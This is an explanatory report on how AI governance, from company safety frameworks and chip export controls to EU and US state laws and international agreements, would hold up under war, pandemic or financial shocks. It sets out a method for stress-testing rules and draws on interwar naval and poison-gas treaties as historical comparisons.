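# How AI governance would hold up in a war, a pandemic or a financial crisis

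## The rules under test and how the test works

AI governance is the set of rules, some of them laws and many voluntary, that limit how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Three kinds of rules now apply to the most advanced systems: the safety policies of the companies that train them, government controls on the chips used for training, and a limited set of international agreements. Almost all of them date from 2022 or later, and they work only if chip factories keep running, officials can meet, and investors accept the cost of caution. A war over Taiwan, a new pandemic or a market crash would upset some of those conditions, and it is an open question which rules would survive.

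No law required Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to delay its next model, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that it had put off pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a mass of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial", according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

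Suppose a Chinese blockade of Taiwan had begun halfway through those six weeks. The idle chips meant for the training run would have become almost impossible to replace, and the US government might have asked for the stronger model early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues against a general halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a blockade would have strengthened that argument. But it would also have left Anthropic's rivals short of chips, so waiting might have put the company at less of a disadvantage than before. Whether the promise held would have depended on how the blockade changed these circumstances, not on the promise's wording.

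### The three sets of rules

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models names thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, tests its new models for them, and applies stronger safeguards to any model that reaches one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have such policies, and Anthropic published its first in September 2023. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises filters on what users ask and what the model answers, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security measures. Another threshold covers models that could automate research, for instance by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers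 at a competitive cost. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers.

These policies began as voluntary promises, and legislators have since turned parts of them into legal duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three US states with laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that the Illinois law starts in 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to register with the state and publish a safety framework. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the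 European Union, the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most major developers have accepted a code of practice on how to comply, but Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, describes the code as contested, non-binding and therefore vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. The United States has no equivalent federal law. President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026, but Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) explains that it is voluntary. The state laws largely let developers choose their own safeguards, so a company that loosened its framework in a crisis would also loosen much of what those laws can hold it to.

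Compute controls are government rules on who may buy, rent or make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. The United States began the present controls in October 2022, when it required licences for exports to China of the most powerful chips and the tools for making them, and it has revised them many times since. The controls are enforceable because the supply chain is narrow, which leaves the US government few firms to watch. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the chips that train frontier models. TSMC, a foundry (a firm that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes nearly all of the most advanced chips produced outside China. Its main factories are in Taiwan, and it buys its equipment from a handful of toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest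 circuits. The US government also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But the controls depend on Taiwan's output and on the goodwill of a few allied governments.

International agreements are the weakest set. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI. It commits its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable a model may be. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can compel a state to do anything. Chatham House attributes the deadlock to the two leading powers, because the United States can regulate its own companies at home and sees no reason to bind them by treaty, while China cannot accept verification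 (checks by one party that another is keeping a rule) that would open model weights and training to outsiders. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauds. But no agreement yet stops either country from training any model it likes, so a shock could disrupt little here besides the talks themselves.

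### Shocks and accidents

A shock is a large event that starts outside AI development and its rules. Emergencies that AI causes are a separate subject, and legislators have given them more thought. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the definitions in the RAISE Act. A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, where death or injury results. A "catastrophic risk" is one in which a model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Because these definitions cover events that start with an AI system, developers would not have to report a virus that jumped from animals to people, or a naval blockade, though either could do far more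 harm.

The two kinds of emergency probably push the rules in different directions. An AI accident draws attention to AI and gives legislators a reason to act, while a war or a pandemic draws attention and money elsewhere and may make governments want more powerful AI sooner. Chatham House suggests that durable international governance may emerge only from a crisis, once inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination. That is plausible after an AI accident that frightens both Washington and Beijing, but much less so in a war between them.

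Some events are hard to classify. A pandemic from a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help would be both a shock and an accident. A slump in AI shares counts as a shock because it begins in the financial markets, though it first hits the companies that keep the frameworks.

### How to stress-test a rule

Bank supervisors use stress tests to judge whether a bank's capital would last through a specified recession. Rules can be tested in a similar way, by keeping a rule fixed, changing the conditions around it, and seeing whether it still works. Governments already do this with ordinary legislation. In *How to stress-test EU policies*, Fernandes and Heflich (2022) give the example of asking whether EU law on legal migration would still work if the internet failed, which parts of the law would help, and what legislators could add. Their study for the European Parliament's research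 service included a pilot on robotics and AI. They also point out that officials in recent crises often skipped impact assessments and public consultation because of urgency, so the procedures for making good rules can also fail in a crisis.

Applied to AI rules, the test has four steps.

1. State the scenario. "A blockade stops all chip shipments from Taiwan for six months" is specific enough to test, and "a crisis in Asia" is not.
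2. List the rule's enabling conditions, meaning the facts outside the rule on which its working depends.
3. Trace how the shock reaches each condition, and how soon.
4. Name the outcome.

In an invented example, two countries agree to let each other's inspectors into their largest data centres every three months to count the chips, and then a pandemic closes borders for nine months. The agreement needs inspectors who can travel, sites that admit visitors, a budget on both sides, and chips that stay where their owners declared them. Inspectors can't travel from the day the borders close, and the sites stop admitting visitors soon afterwards, as data centres send home everyone but essential staff. The budget may well survive. The chips may stay where they were declared too, but neither side can confirm this without visits, and after two missed inspections each has reason to wonder. The rule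 is suspended if the governments formally postpone the visits until borders reopen, and eroding if the visits just lapse. The test also shows a possible repair, which is to allow remote checks so that the agreement doesn't depend on air travel.

A company's safety framework also depends on how its competitors behave, which is easy to miss. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Critics can fairly call this a retreat, but it does acknowledge a dependence that every company's framework has. A shock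 that set developers racing would put direct pressure on such frameworks. The policy is also easy to change, and five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Not all of the changes loosened it. The change log of Anthropic (2026) records that in April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of its board, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

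### Five outcomes

A rule may come through a shock unchanged. If it does not, one or more of five things happen to it.

| Outcome | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A party stops applying a rule for a time while the rule stays in existence. | A government waives its AI testing law for hospitals until an epidemic ends. |
| Exit | A party leaves a rule for good, or lets it expire. | After a clash at sea, a government gives notice and quits an agreement on reporting AI incidents. |
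| Override | A government uses other powers to make someone act against a rule or commitment, or punishes them for keeping it. | A defence ministry orders a developer to remove a filter that its own framework requires. |
| Erosion | A rule stays on paper while compliance, funding or enforcement falls away. | A developer short of cash leaves its framework on its website and cuts the testing team from forty people to six. |
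| Tightening | A shock makes a rule stricter or extends it to more people. | Early in a pandemic, a government extends its checks on biology models from large companies to universities. |

The boundaries are not sharp, and a suspension with no end date can become an exit without anyone deciding on it. One shock can also have opposite effects on different rules. A government at war, for example, might ban more chip exports while pressing its own developers to drop their safeguards. Erosion is the hardest to detect because nobody announces it, and its signs are in budgets, staff numbers and late reports.

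### A test on university rules

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) shows what a strict test of this kind can find. Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and tested each university's set against 15 scenarios, making 75 cases. The stress was growing AI capability, not an outside shock. In the mildest scenarios an AI system helps a person, in the next it carries out a limited task for them, and in the most severe it acts on standing authority with little review, for example by representing a student in an appeal. For each case Poudyal asked whether the documents led to an accountable decision. To do so, they had to cover the situation, name someone with the power and the criteria to decide, give the affected person a procedure, and protect the rights at stake. Poudyal did not average the scores. A case failed if any of these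 requirements was unmet, because even an excellent statement of principle doesn't help a student if nobody has the authority to rule.

The documents settled six cases outright. In another 14 they gave a named person enough criteria and procedure to decide, with a route for review. The remaining 55 had no clear answer. The universities could handle 16 of the 25 mildest cases, four of the 25 in the middle and none of the 25 most severe. Poudyal found no contradictions between documents. In 50 cases the documents named a responsible role, but in terms too general for its holder to know how to decide. One researcher wrote the scenarios and did all the scoring. The figures also don't show how people would act, and people often improvise well where documents give no guidance. Two features of the design still carry over to wars and financial crashes. Poudyal fixed the scenarios and scoring rules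 before judging any case, and he counted a single broken link as a break.

### Limits of the method

A stress test shows how a rule would fare under assumed conditions but doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are. It can show, for example, that compliance with a rule could no longer be verified if borders closed for nine months. Bias can also affect the judgement made at each step. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns of confirmation bias in people who test policies this way. *The Futures Toolkit*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and tells participants not to alter a scenario to make a policy work better.

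History can make predictions about AI governance less speculative, but only to a point. Few comparable sets of rules have been through a major war, a pandemic or a financial collapse, and those few aren't a random sample. Governments mostly sign treaties they already expect to keep, which makes rules look stronger than they are. Historians also write more about collapses than about agreements that held, which makes rules look weaker. Some evidence suggests that lessons from older cases apply to AI. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, historical examples from outside AI raised accuracy in identifying how governance had failed from 0.75 to 0.83. But of the 26 reported AI incidents that the same project recoded, only seven fitted its categories of governance failure, and the rest were harms from products.

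AI also differs from the things that older rules governed. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights in a fraction of the time it took to train them. Supervisors can check a bank's capital against a legal minimum, but no comparable figure exists for a model's safety. Chips are closer to the older cases because they are physical objects that come from a few factories and that inspectors can count. The record of arms control and export controls is therefore a better guide to compute controls than to company frameworks.

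## What AI rules say about emergencies

Most of the rules that restrain advanced AI have no emergency clause, a provision that lets a party suspend, relax or leave a rule in stated circumstances. The European Union's AI Act has one, which specifies what triggers it, who decides and when it ends. The ways out of other rules are less obvious. The company frameworks contain terms about competitors that, in a war, would work much like emergency clauses. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover defence, and the governors of California and New York can suspend state laws under older statutes that do not mention AI.

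The relevant company texts are Anthropic's policy of 8 July 2026, the competitor clause OpenAI announced with its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models.

| Rule | What can switch it off | Who decides | For how long | Does it return by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Loss of a clear lead ends the main promise to delay; the company can also rewrite the policy | Management judges the lead; the board approves rewrites | No limit | The promise revives if the lead does; a rewrite stays |
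| OpenAI's framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | No limit | No |
| Google's framework | Similar public models have weaker safeguards | Google's internal governance bodies | No limit | Only if a later assessment restores it |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Use only for military, defence or national security purposes | Supplier or user, in the first instance | Permanent | Only if the system moves to civilian use |
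| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Exceptional reasons such as public security or protection of life and health | A national supervisor, whom the European Commission can overrule | Until the normal checks are finished | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A conflicting federal contract, or the governor's general emergency power | The contracting parties, or the governor | As long as the contract or emergency lasts | Yes |
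| New York's RAISE Act | The governor's general emergency power | The governor | 30 days at a time, renewable | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | National security interests; exit | Each party | No limit | No |
| US chip export rules | A new rule, or a letter to one firm | The Commerce Department | No limit | No |

### Competitor clauses in company frameworks

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, had an explicit emergency clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, recounts that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. But Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only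 in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not, and the current version has no clause for emergencies. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only if the model could automate its research and one of two conditions holds. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, though this promise lapses if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay as long as that requires.

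A war would probably end both promises without anyone at Anthropic deciding to abandon them. Governments would classify more of their AI programmes, and news of a Chinese laboratory's progress would become scarce and unreliable. Anthropic would then struggle to find clear evidence that no rival was close, or strong evidence that all its rivals were careful. The promises could lapse even if Anthropic were still ahead, because it would no longer be sure of its lead.

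Some procedural checks would still apply in an emergency. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the dangers that other developers' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, so the Trust could refuse. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. However, the board can change the policy after only consulting the Trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. The board could therefore remove the Trust's veto first, though the Trust's role in electing directors makes this less likely.

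The closest thing to an emergency provision in Anthropic's current policy is its treatment of temporary departures from safeguards. After each Risk Report, Anthropic commits to maintaining the safeguards it has described or reporting noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report, which may be six months away. It should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes, as distinct from temporary ones, do not significantly raise the risk. The policy does not define "temporary", and in the first weeks of a war nobody knows how long the war will last.

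Since April 2026 the policy has also included an explicit statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, and no clause required it to do so when it delayed its next model in November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend that delay if security work is unsatisfactory in January. Defenders of the rewrite can argue that a promise fitting the company's incentives is more likely to last than one it would have abandoned under pressure. Critics can reply that outsiders valued the old promise because it would have bound the company even when keeping it was against its interests, as it would be in a war.

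OpenAI's clause has a narrower trigger. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's, which would require little if the rival has none. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the whole document, concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

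The clause may not last in this form. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its Astra model had come close to the threshold for critical hacking ability. New monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin, and OpenAI would find that computing power much harder to spare if a war had cut off the supply of chips. OpenAI still applied the framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and rated Astra as its first model to reach the critical level.

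Google compares its models with those of rivals as part of its ordinary risk assessment. Once a model can help with a biological attack, for example, Google decides whether safeguards have made the remaining risk of release acceptable. It may consider "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models". Google reasons that if a similar model with few safeguards is already available, releasing its own probably adds little danger. It may also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if that protection at least matches what others give similar models. The framework does not require Google to disclose that such a comparison was decisive, or to stay more protective than the rival.

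Some precautions do little good unless every developer takes them. Google says so openly, even about the strong security it recommends for models that could replace whole teams of its researchers. This argument is serious, but it applies poorly to theft during a war. A competitor's poor security excuses poor security at Google only if thieves could get an equivalent model from the competitor. If Google's model is better, an enemy intelligence service may well want that one.

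Suppose that, months into a war, American officials learn that a Chinese state laboratory has a secret model able to automate AI research. Anthropic's promise to hold back while in the lead would lapse. OpenAI's clause would not apply, because the laboratory has not released the model, so OpenAI could loosen its framework only by amending it. Google could not cite the secret model to justify weaker safeguards on a public release either.

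If a small Chinese firm published the weights of a model that can help amateurs make pathogens, OpenAI could lower its requirements after its four checks, and Google could count the publication in favour of releasing its own model. Anthropic could argue that its model adds little to the existing danger, if the board and the Trust agreed. At two of the three companies, such a release could therefore loosen more safeguards than a military breakthrough would.

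### Exclusions and suspensions in law

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever supplies them. The exclusion applies in peacetime as well as in war, but a war would move more systems into it. Because the use must be exclusive, a system sold to an army and to hospitals stays under the Act for its hospital use, and an army's system comes under the Act if the police later adopt it for ordinary law enforcement. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, not to the general-purpose models they are built on, so a developer that sells a model across Europe keeps its duty to assess systemic risks even if defence ministries are among its customers.

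Article 46 of the EU AI Act is a true emergency clause. In a new epidemic, for example, an ambulance service might want software that ranks emergency calls. The Act treats this use as high-risk, so the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 46, the national market surveillance authority may let the service use the software for a limited period while the supplier finishes the assessment. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the substantive requirements. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the authorisation unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

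In urgent cases, police and civil protection agencies may use a system first and request authorisation during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

Article 46 lets the checks happen later but doesn't lower the standards. This helps less than it seems to, because suppliers of most high-risk systems do the assessment themselves and can speed it up without permission. There may also be little for the article to suspend for some time. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

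Article 46 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to frontier models. Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risk since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026. In a crisis, the Commission could not formally suspend those duties, but it could erode them by declining to enforce them.

California's SB 53 has no procedure for suspending its requirements in an emergency, but some of its provisions would matter in a war. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. A Pentagon contract that barred a company from disclosing anything about a military model could therefore override the state's reporting duties for that model, without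 a declaration of emergency or any decision by the state. The duties would presumably apply again when the contract ended. Developers may also redact published documents to protect national security, but they must keep the full versions for five years.

The California Emergency Services Act separately lets the governor suspend a regulatory statute during a state of emergency if strict compliance would hinder efforts to relieve the emergency's effects. That would be hard to show for a law that mostly requires companies to publish safety documents and report incidents. The argument is easier to imagine in a pandemic, if a developer said that the engineers who write those reports were needed for vaccine research. The suspension would end with the emergency, but California's COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

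New York's RAISE Act has no emergency clause, but the governor can suspend specific provisions of state law in a disaster for up to 30 days. The governor can renew the order repeatedly, and the legislature can end it. Someone at least has to look at the suspension again each time it comes up for renewal.

California also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so a wartime change would be lawful on the same terms. Some developers now keep a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's law and the European code of practice, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both. A change to the voluntary Preparedness Framework would therefore not automatically change the legal document, but OpenAI expects to update the legal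 document as its processes change.

The Council of Europe's convention gives governments the most leeway with the fewest formalities. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its "national security interests", provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Each government judges for itself what its security requires and has no duty to notify the others. A party can also withdraw permanently by writing to the Council's Secretary General, with effect a little over three months later. Few would do so in a war, because the exclusions already cover most of what a government would want to do. The convention cannot take effect until five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, which had not happened by the end of 2025.

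### Powers that override

A government that wants a company to break its own framework can use its legal powers instead of relying on an exception in the framework. In the United States, the broadest tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for "national defense", a term that also covers disaster response and the protection of critical infrastructure.

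The act's priority power lets an agency place a rated order by attaching a rating to a contract. The supplier must accept the order, fill it before unrated ones and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. If the Pentagon placed rated orders for AI chips, Nvidia would have to fill them before orders from commercial laboratories. Wilfully refusing a valid order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The act also shields companies from damages and penalties for actions they take to comply.

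Allocation goes further, since it lets the president decide who receives a scarce material, service or facility. To control a civilian market this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used allocation to keep masks and gloves in the country, the first time officials had used it since the Cold War.

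It is disputed whether the act can be used to make a company remove a model's safeguards. The president may require companies to accept contracts for services as well as goods, on conditions the president thinks necessary, and a government lawyer could argue that access to a model without filters is a service on such conditions. But the regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for something it does not supply. A company could reply that a model without its safeguards is a different product, and that the act sets priorities among existing products but does not compel anyone to invent new ones. No court had decided the question when the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026.

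The same act can tighten rules. In October 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, a requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The act also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for carrying out government-approved voluntary agreements. In a chip shortage, developers could in principle use such an agreement to share supplies or adopt common precautions.

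Its main powers are temporary, however. Congress has renewed them many times, and the extension in force during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ran only to 30 September 2026. The government can use them after that date only if Congress renews them again.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. The president could, for example, freeze a Chinese firm's assets or stop it from renting American data centres. If the United States is at war or under attack, the president may also confiscate the property of those responsible. But the act gives the president no general power to make an American developer hand over a model, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it does not authorise tariffs. Emergencies under the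 act lapse after a year unless the president renews them. This has proved a weak limit, since the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force.

The US government can change chip export controls quickly without declaring an emergency. Congress exempted the controls from the requirement to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and from most court review under general administrative law. The Commerce Department can issue a rule that takes effect at once, or notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence. Nvidia received such a letter about its H20 chip in April 2025, and by July the government had assured it that licences would be granted. In a blockade, officials could tighten the controls on the first day and relax them in the second week as part of a bargain.

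### Are vague emergency terms worse than none?

Having no emergency clause can seem safer than having a loose one. A company that drops a safeguard without a clause to cite has visibly broken its word and may damage its reputation. With a loose clause, it can claim to have followed its own policy, and its critics must argue about whether the circumstances qualified. Google's framework is the closest example of this problem. A comparison with rivals can lower the requirement, and outsiders see only part of the assessment, so nobody may notice that the safeguard would have been stronger a year before.

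Few of these rules would stay in force in an emergency just because they lack an emergency clause, though the argument assumes they would. Anthropic's board can amend its policy in a day, California's governor can use a general statute, and the Commerce Department can change a chip rule by letter. When a rule has no emergency clause, people under pressure use a broader power instead, often one that sets no date for restoring the old rule.

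The harm an emergency clause can do depends on more than how vague its trigger is. Nobody could have measured the "extreme emergency" in Anthropic's first policy, but to invoke it the company would have had to consult governments and make a public case. OpenAI's and Google's policies both take rivals' weaker safeguards into account, but only OpenAI promises to acknowledge publicly that it has lowered its own. Article 46 of the EU AI Act has a very broad trigger, "exceptional reasons of public security", yet it is the tightest of these provisions because an authority must approve each system and the permission expires. Vague terms are therefore most dangerous when a party can invoke them silently and indefinitely.

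Even Article 46 has a weakness when requests surge. An authorisation counts as justified if no member state or Commission official objects within 15 days. Reviewers could read three requests a month, but if a pandemic produced three hundred and half the staff were ill, most would pass without anyone reading them.

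## Arms control treaties before and during wars, 1922 to 2026

Few AI rules are old enough to have been through a war, but many arms control treaties have. Governments have used the wartime clauses in these treaties, withdrawn after giving notice, or stayed in while refusing to admit inspectors. In one case, Europe's armies kept to a ban on a weapon that most of them had stockpiled.

### What the law says about treaties in wartime

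Most lawyers now think that war does not in itself dissolve treaties, although a British court in 1817 called them "perishable things" that the first hostilities dissolve. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules, left the effect of war open, as Caflisch explains in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that reports to the UN General Assembly, took up the question in its *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), which do not bind states. Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, even between the countries at war.

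To decide whether a treaty continues during a war, the Commission looks first at any wartime provisions in the treaty. If there are none, it applies the ordinary rules of interpretation, then considers the treaty's subject and the scale of the war. An annex lists kinds of treaty that probably continue, including those on the conduct of war, borders and human rights. It has no category for treaties that limit weapons, so whether an arms limit with no war clause continues is open to dispute.

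The Commission also distinguishes between attackers and victims. A state defending itself may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its defence, but it may not set aside provisions designed for wartime. An aggressor may not suspend or leave a treaty if it would gain by doing so. But the Commission relies mainly on the UN Security Council to identify the aggressor, and China, Russia and the United States can each veto that finding.

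A government can also argue that circumstances have changed, but Article 62 of the Vienna Convention makes this difficult. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must be unforeseen by the parties and radically transform the obligations still to be performed. The state cannot have caused the change by breaching the treaty itself. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note on leaving an energy treaty, describes this ground as well established but available only in exceptional circumstances. A government that signed an AI treaty in 2027 would find it hard to argue later that a blockade of Taiwan was unforeseen.

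### Naval limits, 1922 to 1939

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan faced a battleship race that none of them wanted to pay for. *Disarmament in Perspective* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1968), a study of interwar agreements, finds that saving money mattered at least as much as the desire for peace. The Washington Naval Treaty (printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches.

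The treaty listed every ship that each navy could keep. Navies had to sink the rest, break them up or turn them into targets, and they had to remove the guns, ammunition and radio equipment within six months. There were no inspectors. Governments told one another what they were building, and naval attachés watched the shipyards.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a party at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, if it notified the others that the emergency required it. Even then, it could not turn a scrapped ship back into a warship or use a warship that its yards were building for another country. If circumstances changed in a way short of war, a party could only call a conference. A party had to give two years' notice to leave, and the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936.

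The shock to the Washington Naval Treaty was Japan's turn to conquest, which began with its seizure of Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. In the accompanying note, Ambassador Saito rejected the system of ratios and denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". US Secretary of State Cordell Hull conceded that any nation had the right not to renew the treaty (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934). Washington had little to bargain with. The American fleet was below its treaty limits, and because the public opposed rearmament, the government could not threaten a new building race, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study.

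The notice period still had some effect. In 1936 Britain used a clause in a related 1930 treaty to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit. The United States and Japan said they would keep extra ships to match. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) notes that all three acted within the rules. So Japan was still adjusting its fleet by the treaty procedure more than a year after giving notice.

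Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in London in March 1936 (text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). It dropped the ratios but kept limits on the size of ships. Each party had to send the others a ship's dimensions, speed and guns at least four months before laying its keel. Under an "escalator clause", if a country outside the treaty built an oversized ship, the parties could exceed the limits too, after giving their reasons and consulting for three months.

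In 1938 the parties to the 1936 naval treaty used its clause for raising the limit on ship size, although they could not prove that the clause's condition applied. Japan refused to say what it was building. Hull (1938) told the US embassy in London that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized Japanese ship. A few days later he proposed telling the other parties that Japan's silence left no alternative but to accept the reports of oversized ships. On 30 June the parties raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The British naval minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard, 1938). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

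The reports were correct but underestimated the ships. Japan had begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. According to NavWeaps, most foreign attachés in Tokyo had guessed about 45,000 tons. In October 1942 US naval intelligence put the *Yamato* and its sister ship at 35,000. Experts estimated at least 60,000 tons only in February 1944, after an aircraft photographed one of the ships, and an intelligence bulletin still listed 40,000 that August. Outsiders could see that Japan was building battleships, but for years they could not establish how powerful the ships were.

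Britain suspended the whole London treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany (U.S. Department of State, 1939). France followed a week later. The United States was neutral, but it suspended the treaty on 2 October because several other parties had done so (Hull, 1939). The parties were supposed to agree after the war on a date for resuming their obligations, but the treaty expired at the end of 1942, while they were still fighting, so the obligations never resumed.

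### Poison gas, 1925 to 1945

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and it had no inspectors. Many parties, including Britain and France, reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, which made the protocol largely a ban on first use. Japan and the United States signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

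Italy was a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, when it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Ethiopia had joined the protocol that year. From December, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on soldiers and civilians. Italy's defenders called this a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, but the protocol had no exception for reprisals of that kind. The League of Nations imposed sanctions over the invasion but lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won. Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. The major armies in Europe did not use gas in battle against one another during the Second World War, although they had large stocks.

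Fear of retaliation explains much of this pattern. Ethiopia had no gas and China had almost none, so Italy and Japan risked little by using it against them. Britain and Germany could have gassed each other's cities. Churchill threatened in 1942 to use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt gave similar warnings to Japan and then to all the Axis powers. Fear of retaliation still deterred Germany even though it was partly mistaken. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but some of its experts believed that the Allies had them too.

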